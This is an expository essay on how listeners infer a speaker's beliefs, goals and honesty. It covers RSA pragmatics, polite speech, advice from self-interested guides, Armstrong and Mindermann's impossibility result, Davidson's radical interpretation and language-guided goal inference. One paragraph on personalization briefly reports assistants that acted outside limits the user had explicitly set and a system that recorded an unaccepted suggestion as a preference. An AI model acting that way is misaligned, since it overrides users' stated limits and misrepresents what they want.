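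The guide can give an *instruction* to take a particular kind of mushroom, or a *description* of what one feature is worth. A tourist who takes an instruction literally picks at random wherever that mushroom is missing, but can apply a description in any patch that has the feature. Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (worth −1) and a solid blue one (worth −2). With the researchers' settings for a literal tourist, three of the guide's possible messages produce these average rewards per patch:

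| Message | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best if the tourist is visiting only this patch. For two patches, it is better to tell the tourist about spots. For four, the best of the three messages is the one about green mushrooms, even though none are in view. Sumers and colleagues found a similar shift in simulations, where guides who could use either instructions or descriptions used only descriptions once the horizon was longer than two patches.

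A listener who considers why the guide gave an instruction can learn more from it than one who takes it literally. If the guide recommends the spotted red mushroom over the striped red one, the tourist can infer that spots are probably better than stripes, and use this to choose in patches with no red mushrooms.

### When the listener assumes too long a horizon

The tourist may not know how far ahead the guide was thinking. In one set of simulations, Sumers and colleagues had the guide consider only the first patch, while the tourist assumed the guide was considering later ones too. The tourist generalised too far from remarks that were only about three mushrooms, and earned less in later patches than a tourist who took the same words literally. Reasoning about the speaker can therefore be worse than taking the words literally if the listener is wrong about the speaker's aim.

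Their remedy is to treat the horizon as another unknown, infer it together with the rewards, and add up over the possible horizons:

$$P_L(\theta \mid u, O) \propto \sum_H P_S(u \mid \theta, O, H)\,P(H)\,P(\theta)$$

This can work because the kind of message is evidence about the horizon. Suppose an onlooker knows what the mushrooms are worth and thinks the guide is equally likely to have one, two or four patches in mind. The guide has only the three messages in the table and chooses between them by a softmax with a rationality parameter of 3. After "Take the spotted red one", the onlooker gives a probability of 0.53 to a horizon of one patch and 0.14 to four. After "Green is worth 2", the probability of four patches is 0.77. The tourist doesn't know the values either, so they draw more cautious conclusions. In the simulations, those conclusions were enough to avoid the harm from assuming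 too long a horizon.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) then tested the approach on messages from real people. Ninety-nine participants each chose messages from menus to advise 28 tourists, who would each visit one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others. The researchers gave all 2,772 messages to five model listeners and calculated how well each listener would do in future patches.

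| Listener | Average reward in future patches |
|---|---|
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows the tourist's real itinerary | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

A listener who knew the value of every feature would average 1.75, so one message gave a little over half of that. Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing the itinerary, probably because people didn't adjust their messages to the itinerary exactly as the theory predicts. Even the listener who always assumed four patches did better than the literal one, so the experiment didn't reproduce the harm seen in the simulations. But the simulated guides all chose messages for a single patch, while about two thirds of the messages in the experiment were for tourists visiting more than one.

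The paper's appendix shows that the benefit came entirely from instructions. Compared with taking the words literally, inferring the horizon and the rewards together raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The modelled guide will exaggerate if that helps the tourist choose well, so a listener who hears that spots are worth 1 suspects they may be worth 2. The real guides almost always gave the true value, so the listener would have done better to take their descriptions literally.

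Sumers and colleagues fixed both the guides' beliefs and their goals. They taught participants the value of each feature, ended the session for anyone who failed a quiz on these values, and asked the rest to be as helpful as possible. The listener in this experiment recovers what they call the speaker's reward function, which is also the guide's belief about which mushrooms are good. The listener can infer what the guide wants from this belief only because the guide wants the tourist to find good mushrooms.

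AI assistants that remember what their users say have a version of the horizon problem. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that without a reminder in the prompt, language models often failed to apply a stated preference in new situations where the same reasons held. Assistants can also apply a preference too widely. *PairPref* (2026) tests for both errors with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and request, but the preference should affect the answer in only one. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes agents that followed an instruction outside limits the user had explicitly set. In another case, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors. The user never took up the idea, but the system recorded it as the user's preference, and a model later cited it to justify a choice.

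### Wanting to be kind

People also choose their words to affect how the listener feels. Suppose Ann bakes a cake and Bob tells her it is amazing. The cake is either good or bad, and Bob is either being honest or being kind, in which case he would praise any cake. If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, his praise rules out only the one in which the cake is bad and he is being honest. The probability that the cake is good rises from a half to two thirds, and so does the probability that Bob is being kind. If he had said it was terrible, Ann would know the cake was bad and he was being honest.

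Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Talking with tact*, extended RSA to a speaker who cares about both accuracy and the listener's feelings. A later version, in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020), combines the two goals with a single weight $\phi$:

$$U(u,s) = \phi \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] - C(u)$$

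The first part is the usual reward for informing the listener. In the second, $V(s)$ is how much the listener would like $s$ to be true, so the speaker gains by making the listener expect good news, whether or not it is correct. The pragmatic listener infers the state and the speaker's goal together:

$$P_{L_1}(s,\phi \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s,\phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

In the 2016 experiments, participants read about speakers like Bob, who called a cake, talk or cello solo terrible, bad, okay, good or amazing. Thirty-five participants learned whether the speaker wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and guessed the speaker's real opinion on a scale of five hearts. They guessed a lower opinion from praise if the speaker wanted to be nice than if the speaker wanted to be honest. Another 45 participants learned the speaker's real opinion and rated how likely each goal was. They considered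 a speaker most honest when the words matched the opinion, and nicer the more positive the words were. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the average guesses about opinions and 82 per cent in the ratings of goals.

The model did poorly on mean speakers. When someone who wanted to be mean called a cake amazing, participants suspected sarcasm and concluded that the cake was below average, which the model could not predict. The model also treated niceness and meanness as exact opposites, whereas participants rated truthful praise as both honest and nice but didn't think a truthful "terrible" was especially mean.

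Yoon and colleagues gave one group the speaker's goal and the other the speaker's opinion, so nobody had to infer both from the words, which made the task much easier. For example, Ann can tell from "amazing" that Bob is being kind if she already knows that her cake is bad, and she can ignore the word altogether if she knows that he is being kind. The experiments support each inference separately, but they don't show that a listener who knows neither the opinion nor the goal can infer both.

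In the 2020 study of how speakers choose polite words, 202 participants learned how good a poem or performance really was, on a scale from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. They then completed a sentence that began "It was" or "It wasn't" and ended with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work deserved no hearts and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, participants often chose "It wasn't terrible" or "It wasn't bad".

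A model with only those two goals didn't explain this preference, so Yoon and colleagues added a third, the wish to appear both honest and kind, which they had never mentioned to participants. With all three goals, the model made the observed choices at least 50,000 times more probable than the next best version did. This is perhaps the best example in the polite-speech work of wording that reveals an unstated goal. But the researchers knew the speakers' opinions and other goals, and had limited them to eight phrases. A wish to appear a certain way also makes goals harder to infer. In this model, a speaker who wants to seem informative is harsher than one who only wants to inform.

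People outside the laboratory have far more than eight phrases to choose from. In *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), participants could answer freely, and one told the writer of a zero-heart poem, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." The reply praises the writer and avoids judging the poem. To infer a goal from it, an RSA listener would need to know what else the speaker might have said, and nobody can list all the alternatives. *The alignment model of indirect communication* covers another social goal, avoiding a clash of opinions. Its speaker can make an indirect remark to test whether the other person agrees, and infer their opinion as the conversation goes on.

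### Learning from an ambiguous word

A speaker can learn what a listener wants in much the same way, by using an ambiguous word and seeing which object the listener picks. Suppose a striped cloud and a spotted circle are both red, and the speaker asks for "the red one". If the listener picks the cloud, they may like clouds or stripes.

Achimova, Eisemann and Butz, in *Bayesian inference in dialogue*, asked people to draw conclusions like this over four rounds with the same listener. An RSA model that carried its conclusions from one round to the next predicted their answers better than one that started afresh each time. Achimova, Scontras and colleagues (2023), in *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games*, tested how well 55 participants could draw such conclusions by watching simulated listeners who ranked three colours, shapes or textures. Participants identified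 the favourite 86 per cent of the time when they saw the listener choose it over each of the other two. When they saw only the first choice beat the second and the second beat the third, they identified the favourite half the time, compared with a third if they had guessed. Some seemed to forget the earlier rounds and named whatever had won most recently. Participants had been told that listeners always picked their "favourite", which may have encouraged this.

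A second experiment, with 95 participants after exclusions, let people choose the words themselves. They identified the favourite 72 per cent of the time in the harder case, and more than half used ambiguous words well above the chance rate. Those who chose more useful words learned more, and the quality of their choices accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how much they learned. Part of that relationship is built into the game, since a word that fits only one object can't reveal a preference. Some participants avoided ambiguity even though the goal was to learn the listener's preferences.

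The simulated listeners could see every object, understood every word, and always picked their favorite of the objects that fit the description, so their choices depended only on their preferences. Achimova and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the task whether a choice comes from a preference or from some other factor. A real person who hears "the red one" and hands over the cloud may have no interest in clouds and just think the speaker wanted it.

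## Why the same words fit many combinations of belief, goal and honesty

Listeners in these experiments rarely had to infer a speaker's beliefs, goals and honesty all at once, because the researchers had fixed or revealed some of them. Outside the laboratory, a listener may not know any of the three, and a sentence that fits one combination usually fits others. Someone who thinks language only relocates the problem could argue that listening for longer won't help, because the same three unknowns have to explain each new sentence.

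### Three guides at a fork

A walker comes to a fork where one path is safe and the other isn't, and asks a local guide which to take. The guide says, "Go left." Perhaps the guide thinks the left path is safe, or perhaps the guide owns the café at the end of it and wants customers.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes a speaker who can have both kinds of motive. If the listener does $a$, the listener gets a reward $R_L(a)$ and the speaker gets a reward $R_S(a)$. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

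$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

The *benevolence weight* $\lambda$ is 1 for a speaker who cares only about the listener and 0 for one who cares only about themselves. The speaker predicts what a trusting listener would do after each possible utterance, then chooses one using the same softmax as in the basic RSA model, with a rationality parameter $\beta$.

The fork is an invented example that applies this model to a speaker who may be wrong about the facts. Suppose the safe path is worth 1 to the walker and the other path 0, and the walker will follow any advice. The guide thinks left is safe with probability $b$, so the guide expects the walker to get $b$ from going left and $1-b$ from going right, a difference of $2b-1$. The guide also gains $r$ personally if the walker goes left. The log-odds of the advice, which are the logarithm of the chance of "Go left"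 divided by the chance of "Go right", are then:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \beta\big[\lambda(2b-1) + (1-\lambda)r\big]$$

Here are three guides the walker might have met.

| Guide | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | $b$ | $r$ | Log-odds | Chance of saying "Go left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | any | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Victor | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Pia | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

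Nora cares only about the walker and thinks the left path is probably safe. Victor thinks it is probably dangerous, but he earns so much from people who take it that he sends them there anyway. Pia agrees with Nora about the paths and has nothing to gain. She cares half as much about the walker as Nora, but she is twice as consistent in choosing the option she prefers, so she is as likely as Nora to send the walker left.

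A walker who thinks they are equally likely to have met any of the three guides will still think so after hearing "Go left." Their best estimate of the guide's opinion therefore stays at the average of the three, a 0.6 chance that the left path is safe. A walker who assumes that all guides are like Nora will estimate 0.8 instead. If the guide is actually Victor, his opinion is 0.2, and the walker should go right.

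### What would tell the guides apart

Suppose an observer watches each guide give advice at many forks and knows what the guide believes about each fork, perhaps because both have read the same reports on the paths. The observer can then see how the advice changes with the guide's beliefs.

| Guide and gain from "left" | $b = 0.2$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, any gain | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
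| Victor, gain of 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pia, no gain | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Pia, gain of 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Victor now looks different from Nora because he usually recommends the left path even when he thinks it is dangerous. Pia makes the same recommendations as Nora until somebody offers Pia money.

If the observer plots the log-odds against $2b-1$, each guide's advice falls on a straight line. Its slope is $\beta\lambda$, and its intercept, the value when the guide thinks the paths are equally safe, is $\beta(1-\lambda)r$. An observer who knows $r$ can therefore calculate both parameters:

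$$\beta = \text{slope} + \frac{\text{intercept}}{r}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{slope}}{\beta}$$

Victor's line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1.8, which gives $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. With a gain of 1.8, Pia's line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 3.6, which gives $\beta = 4$ and again $\lambda = 0.5$.

The calculation fails if $r$ is zero, because the intercept is then zero for everyone and the slope gives only the product of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The observer therefore can't tell how much a guide with no personal stake would care about one. The calculation also fails if the observer doesn't know $r$. Victor's line would also fit someone with $\beta = 4$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and a gain of only 0.6, who is more selfish than Victor but has less to gain.

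The listener's task is hardest when they don't know $b$, which is usually what they want to find out. Suppose a guide says "Go left" 69 per cent of the time at one kind of fork and 88 per cent of the time at another. Someone with Nora's motives would do this if they gave the left path a 0.7 chance of being safe at the first kind and were certain it was safe at the second. Someone with Victor's motives would do the same if they were certain the left path was dangerous at the first kind and gave it a 0.6 chance of being safe at the second. Adding more kinds of fork doesn't help much, since each brings its own unknown belief. The walker might later find out which paths were safe, but because an honest guide can be mistaken, this reveals what the guide believed only if the walker also knows how well informed the guide was.

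Some partial answers need less information. If Victor stops earning anything from the left path, his chance of recommending it falls from 0.77 to 0.35. When the guide has nothing to gain, the path they recommend more often is the one they think is safer, for any positive $\beta$ and $\lambda$, but this doesn't show how confident they are. The simplest setting in *Rational vigilance* removes most of the problem by assuming that the listener already knows the speaker's gain and benevolence and has to infer only how good the recommended action is. This is a sensible model of someone taking advice from a close friend or an estate agent on commission.

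### Any behaviour fits any goal

One might hope to escape by finding a better equation than the one for the guides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no equation can do this without help from assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, where the planner is whatever turns wants into behaviour. It includes the person's skill and biases, as well as any errors that come from false beliefs. The output is a policy $\pi$, a complete rule for what the person would do in every situation:

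$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and wants to recover $R$. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces $\pi$. The observer already knows the whole policy and could predict everything the person will ever do, so further observation can't help.

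The result covers speech because speaking is an action. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a "situation" in their framework can include everything that has happened so far, so it can include the conversation. The policy therefore includes what the guide would say if the walker asked "Are you sure?", offered money for the truth, or came back with a broken leg. The theorem applies to these answers as well as to the first piece of advice.

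A planner that ignores what a person wants is a silly explanation, and it seems that a preference for simple explanations should rule it out. This is how scientists usually deal with the fact that infinitely many theories fit any data. The main result of the paper is that it doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it, and compare a realistic account of a person with three absurd ones. Applied to a guide, the absurd accounts would be these:

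- The guide wants nothing at all, and just happens to talk like this.
- The guide's only wish, at every moment, is to say exactly what they do say.
- The guide hates saying exactly those things, and always does whatever they hate most.

Each of these needs a program that reproduces the guide's behaviour, plus a few extra lines. A realistic account must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than any of them. It is probably longer, because it has to specify how much each bias affects each decision, and why. For example, people who have just seen an irrelevant number change how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

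Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd accounts are close to the shortest possible, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They offer the claim that realistic accounts are longer as a conjecture, and support it with arguments about how complicated and variable human judgements of rationality are. But even without the conjecture, simplicity can't tell a realistic account from its mirror image. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then:

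$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Nora's mirror image wants the walker to get hurt but reliably picks the advice that is worst for that purpose, so she too says "Go left" with probability 0.77. No observation of either speaker can tell them apart. Her description is also about as short as Nora's, because a program for her needs only two extra minus signs. RSA models exclude her because the modeller chooses a positive rationality parameter.

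### Asking people what they want

Armstrong and Mindermann consider using people's own assessments of how rational they are, but point out that these assessments change for trivial reasons. In one study they cite, the order of the questions affected what people said about their own values. In another, participants disagreed about which answer to a decision problem was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. An observer who relies on such statements has to decide which to believe, and that requires a view about when people understand themselves.

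Their poker example shows how the same action can fit different pairs of belief and desire. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational in either case, given what she believes.

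Suppose Alice says, "I'm only here for the money." She would say this if it were true. She might also say it if she were in love with Bob and wanted to flatter him by losing on purpose, since that works only if he doesn't notice. Her remark helps the observer decide between money and romance only if the observer has some idea of how likely a person in love is to say such a thing.

In practice, people would watch what Alice does in other hands, especially hands where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work for a human observer, but only because the observer already assumes a lot about how people's wants, beliefs and actions fit together. They also consider looking inside Alice. If her decision procedure estimated her chance of winning from the cards and then called if the chance was high, she would seem to want the money. But this works only if the part labelled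 "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and deciding whether it does also requires interpretation.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, which would be impossible if they relied only on behaviour and simplicity. They must therefore share other assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them will be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data.

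So the theorem shows that an observer needs some assumption, but not that all assumptions are equally risky. To rule out Nora's mirror image, the walker has to assume that people tend to choose what they want over what they don't want, which hardly anyone would doubt. To rule out Victor, the walker has to assume that the guide isn't making money from the left path. That could easily be false, but the walker could check it by asking who owns the café. The theorem also applies to speech and action in the same way, so it gives no reason to think that either is better evidence than the other.

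### When the meaning is unknown too

The walker at least knows what "left" means. The philosopher Donald Davidson studied a harder version of the problem, in which an interpreter meets a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language and has to work out what the words mean along with everything else. He called this *radical interpretation*. He developed the idea from a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. Quine, in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai!"

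When a speaker sees a rabbit and says "gavagai", they may mean something like "there's a rabbit", or "there's a hare" if they mistook the rabbit for a hare. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson said that whether a speaker accepts a sentence as true is a "vector of two forces", what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. An interpreter can therefore keep almost any translation by changing which beliefs they attribute to the speaker. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, calls this a problem of compensating adjustments. He points out that the mathematician Frank Ramsey had faced the same problem with beliefs and desires, because a different guess about how likely someone thinks an outcome is can make up for a different guess about how much they want it.

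Davidson's solution for meaning and belief was a *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent, and that when something obvious happens in front of them both, the speaker believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same position. If the interpreter sees a rabbit, the speaker probably sees one too, so the interpreter can assign a meaning to "gavagai". Davidson considered these assumptions necessary rather than generous, because he thought that if an interpreter can't find a largely sensible pattern in what someone says and does, there is nothing to interpret. The interpreter can still conclude that the speaker is mistaken when that makes better sense of the speaker's words and actions overall.

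This leaves out what the speaker wants, and Davidson came to think that an interpreter can't ignore that. The simplest evidence that someone accepts a sentence is that they sincerely assert it. But Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, argues that nothing can count as a reason for thinking someone accepts a sentence unless the interpreter already assumes a lot about that person's intentions and values. The walker has the same difficulty with Victor. The interpreter also needs to know how strongly the speaker believes things. In an example of Davidson's that Rabinowicz quotes, someone who becomes more confident that there is a patter on the roof should also become more confident that it is raining. Links like this help the interpreter translate sentences about things that nobody can point to.

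### Three unknowns from one kind of choice

In a 1980 essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson proposed a "unified theory" that would recover belief, desire and meaning together. Ramsey had already shown how to recover belief and desire from people's choices between gambles, but his method requires the interpreter to know how the person understood each gamble. Davidson wanted to start instead from which of two sentences a person would rather have true, because an interpreter can know this before knowing what either sentence means.

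The interpreter first looks for a word that joins two sentences the way "not both" does in English. Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people are indifferent to a sentence that is true whatever happens, such as "I will win or I won't." If a person would be pleased to learn that a sentence is true, they can't also be pleased to learn that it is false. According to Davidson, conditions like these restrict the pattern of preferences so tightly that only a word meaning "not both" could fit. The interpreter can then use that word to define "not", "and" and "or".

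Next come the beliefs. Write $\text{des}(s)$ for how much the person would like $s$ to be true, on a scale where a sentence that is true whatever happens scores zero, and $\sim s$ for "not $s$". Then:

$$\text{prob}(s) = \frac{1}{1 - \text{des}(s)/\text{des}(\sim s)}$$

Suppose someone assigns a desirability of 3 to winning a prize and −1 to not winning. The formula gives them a belief of 0.25 that they will win. Since they are indifferent to "I will win or I won't", the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is, must sum to zero, and 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.

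The interpreter works out the meanings last. If the speaker becomes confident that a certain sentence is true whenever the coffee is ready, and loses that confidence when it isn't, the interpreter can tentatively translate the sentence as "The coffee is ready." For sentences about less visible things, the interpreter relies on what the speaker treats as evidence for them.

It is an impressive construction, but it doesn't fully separate belief from desire. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that preferences in Jeffrey's theory determine only the product of probability and desirability. In the prize example, the product for winning is $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$. A person who gave winning a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.875 would have the same product. If the other numbers change to match, this person's preferences between sentences are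 identical to the original person's:

| Sentence | Probability, first version | Desirability, first version | Probability, second version | Desirability, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will win the prize | 0.25 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.875 |
| I won't win the prize | 0.75 | −1 | 0.60 | −1.25 |
| It will rain | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

In the first version, the person thinks rain is more likely than winning, and in the second they think the reverse. An interpreter who knew all of the person's preferences between sentences still couldn't tell which they believed.

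Davidson accepted that his method allowed more than one interpretation in this way. He compared competing interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are different ways of recording the same facts. That comparison seems to understate the difference in the prize example, because switching between the two interpretations reverses which event the person expects more, while switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes which of two days was warmer.

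Other decision theories can remove this ambiguity, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each requires something an interpreter in Davidson's position can't have. Leonard Savage's theory requires people to have preferences about impossible actions. Even in a relaxed version, some action must have the same result whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. James Joyce's theory adds facts about which events a person thinks more likely, but these are part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley's theory uses preferences between "if" sentences. Someone might prefer "if there's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if there's beef, there will be beer", but it is hard to think of a choice that would show this to an interpreter who didn't already understand the word "if".

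Hattiangadi and Stefánsson were testing the claim that the physical facts about a person settle what that person believes, wants and means. A listener in an ordinary conversation has a less ambitious task, and Davidson said that he wasn't describing how people understand one another in real life. His theory matters here because it shows how much an interpreter can infer from a very limited kind of evidence by making very strong assumptions about rationality. Even with those assumptions, an interpreter can attribute a different belief to the speaker and still fit the evidence by also attributing a different desire.

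### What a shared language settles

Most listeners share a language with the speaker, which removes many of the possibilities that troubled Davidson's interpreter. The philosopher David Lewis (1974) worked on a version of Davidson's puzzle, in which an interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to find his beliefs, desires and meanings. A year later, Lewis gave an influential account of what it means for a population to share a language. In a passage quoted in *Lewis on languages and language* (2009), he says that a population uses a language by having "a convention of truthfulness and trust" in it.

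*Truthfulness* means trying never to say anything that is false in the language, and *trust* means expecting others to be truthful and so believing what they say. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Lewis, a common interest in communication sustains the convention, and a convention always has alternatives that would have worked. English speakers could have used "left" to mean right and found their way around just as well. In Lewis's earlier account, the convention required only truthfulness, and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether there was any good reason to add trust.

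On either version, the meaning of "left" depends on how a whole population uses the word. The walker therefore doesn't need to consider whether Victor privately uses "left" to mean right and was giving honest advice. That reading would fit Victor's behaviour, but it conflicts with how everyone else in the valley talks, including to Victor. A demonstration, such as opening the left-hand cupboard, usually has no publicly agreed meaning, which is one reason to expect words to be more informative than actions.

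Davidson didn't think conventions could explain meaning. He thought that we understand rules and conventions only by understanding people's intentions and beliefs, so an account of meaning that starts with conventions assumes what it is meant to explain. He also thought conventions were unnecessary in principle, because a listener who can tell what a speaker intends doesn't need to share a practice with them. He may be right about the foundations of language, but the walker can still rely on the shared use of "left" because the people around them already use the word in the same way.

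The convention can survive many violations, so it can't guarantee that a particular speaker is being truthful on a particular occasion. Victor's advice depends on the convention, since nobody would take the left path on his word if people in the valley didn't generally tell the truth about paths. But Victor and the walker don't fully share the interest in communication that keeps the convention going. A common language therefore more or less settles what the words mean but leaves open $b$, $\lambda$ and $r$, the unknowns that made the three guides impossible to tell apart.

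### How honest the speaker has to be

Whether it helps to replace one uncertainty with another depends on how much the listener knows about each. In the kitchen example, the onlooker still thought tea and coffee equally likely when the person said, "I'm getting the tea." Suppose that someone who wants tea always says so, while someone who wants coffee admits it with probability $q$ and otherwise claims to be getting tea. After hearing the sentence, the onlooker should give this probability to the person wanting tea:

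$$P(\text{wants tea}) = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

If $q$ is 1, the onlooker is certain, and if $q$ is 0, the sentence gives no information and the probability stays at 0.5. If $q$ is 0.9, the probability is 0.91. As the sceptical view predicts, the uncertainty has moved from what the person wants to whether they would admit it. But the onlooker may well know more about the second question than about the first. Few people lie about hot drinks, and an onlooker who is fairly sure of this can become fairly sure about the tea.

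The sceptic can reply that $q$ is harder to learn than it looks. It is how often this person tells the truth when they want the coffee, which may differ from how often people in general tell the truth, or even from how often this person has done so in the past. Suppose a flatmate has announced what they were fetching a hundred times and has never lied, but there was plenty of both each time. That record is very weak evidence of what the flatmate would say on a morning when there is only enough coffee for one. Victor could have an equally good record if, until last week, the café had been on the safe path.

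## Reading words and actions together

When a flatmate says "I'm getting the tea", an onlooker can also watch which cupboard they open. People who think speech and action must be read together accept that each fits many goals on its own, but argue that one goal has to explain both. This rules out any goal that would explain the sentence but not what the flatmate does next. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for robots that help people. The robot uses a person's request to interpret their actions, and their actions to interpret a vague request. If a person says they want a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, the words allow many dishes and the water could be for rice, but together they suggest pasta.

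### One goal, a plan and an instruction

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models this reasoning in a computer game. A human and a robot move through a maze to fetch one of four coloured gems, which only the human can pick up. Locked doors block the way to some gems, and each door needs a key of the same colour.

In one maze, the human can walk straight to the green gem, but the red, yellow and blue gems are behind a red door and a blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Someone who wanted the green gem wouldn't need to ask, and someone who wanted the red gem would ask for the red door, which is closer to it. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, and an onlooker has to watch where the human goes to find out which one they want.

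The model gives each gem $g$ the same prior probability. A planner then computes a plan $\pi_g$ for reaching each gem, as if the human and robot were a single agent with a shared goal. The planner uses the same softmax as an RSA speaker, so moves on a short route to the gem are likely, and detours are unlikely but possible.

Next, an utterance model takes the best plan for each gem and keeps only the actions the robot has to perform, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, estimates how likely a person would be to request those actions in the words the human used. Finally, the model multiplies the probabilities of the instruction $u$ and of each move $a_\tau$ so far:

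$$P(g \mid u, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid \pi_g)$$

The calculation below uses invented numbers for a human who asks for the blue door and then heads in a direction consistent with wanting either the red or the blue gem.

| Gem | Chance of the words | Chance of the move | Probability after the words only | After the move only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
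| Green | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Red | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Yellow | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Blue | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The words alone don't distinguish the blue gem from the yellow one, and the move alone doesn't distinguish it from the red one, but only the blue gem explains both well.

To compare the model with people, Ying and colleagues made 20 animations and wrote an instruction for each. They showed the animations to 120 participants, half of whom also saw the instructions. At several points in each animation, participants ticked every gem they thought might be the team's goal. The model's probabilities correlated with the average answers at 0.965 for participants who saw the instructions and 0.925 for those who didn't. The next table shows the average probability that people and the model gave to the correct gem.

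| Observer | First judgement | Middle judgement | Last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People who did not | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Participants made the first judgement before anyone had moved, so they reached about 0.5 from the instruction alone and needed the actions to get further. But those who never saw the instruction had almost caught up by the end, when the human was close to the gem. In this game, then, the words mostly helped participants get there sooner, which is valuable to an assistant who has to help early. The result doesn't show that words can make clear something that actions would have left unclear.

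### When the observer has to help

The robot in the maze has a harder task than an onlooker because it has to act before it knows the goal. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) adapted the model for this role as CLIPS. An onlooker can treat everything the team does as evidence about its goal, but a robot that counted its own actions as evidence could mislead itself. If it had stood still so far, it might conclude that the human wanted a gem they could reach without help. CLIPS therefore infers the goal only from the human's words and moves. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals it still considers possible.

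Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the three plates imply that the human needs three of each. The table shows the average probability that CLIPS and two reduced versions of it assigned to the human's true goal.

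| Evidence used | Mazes | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

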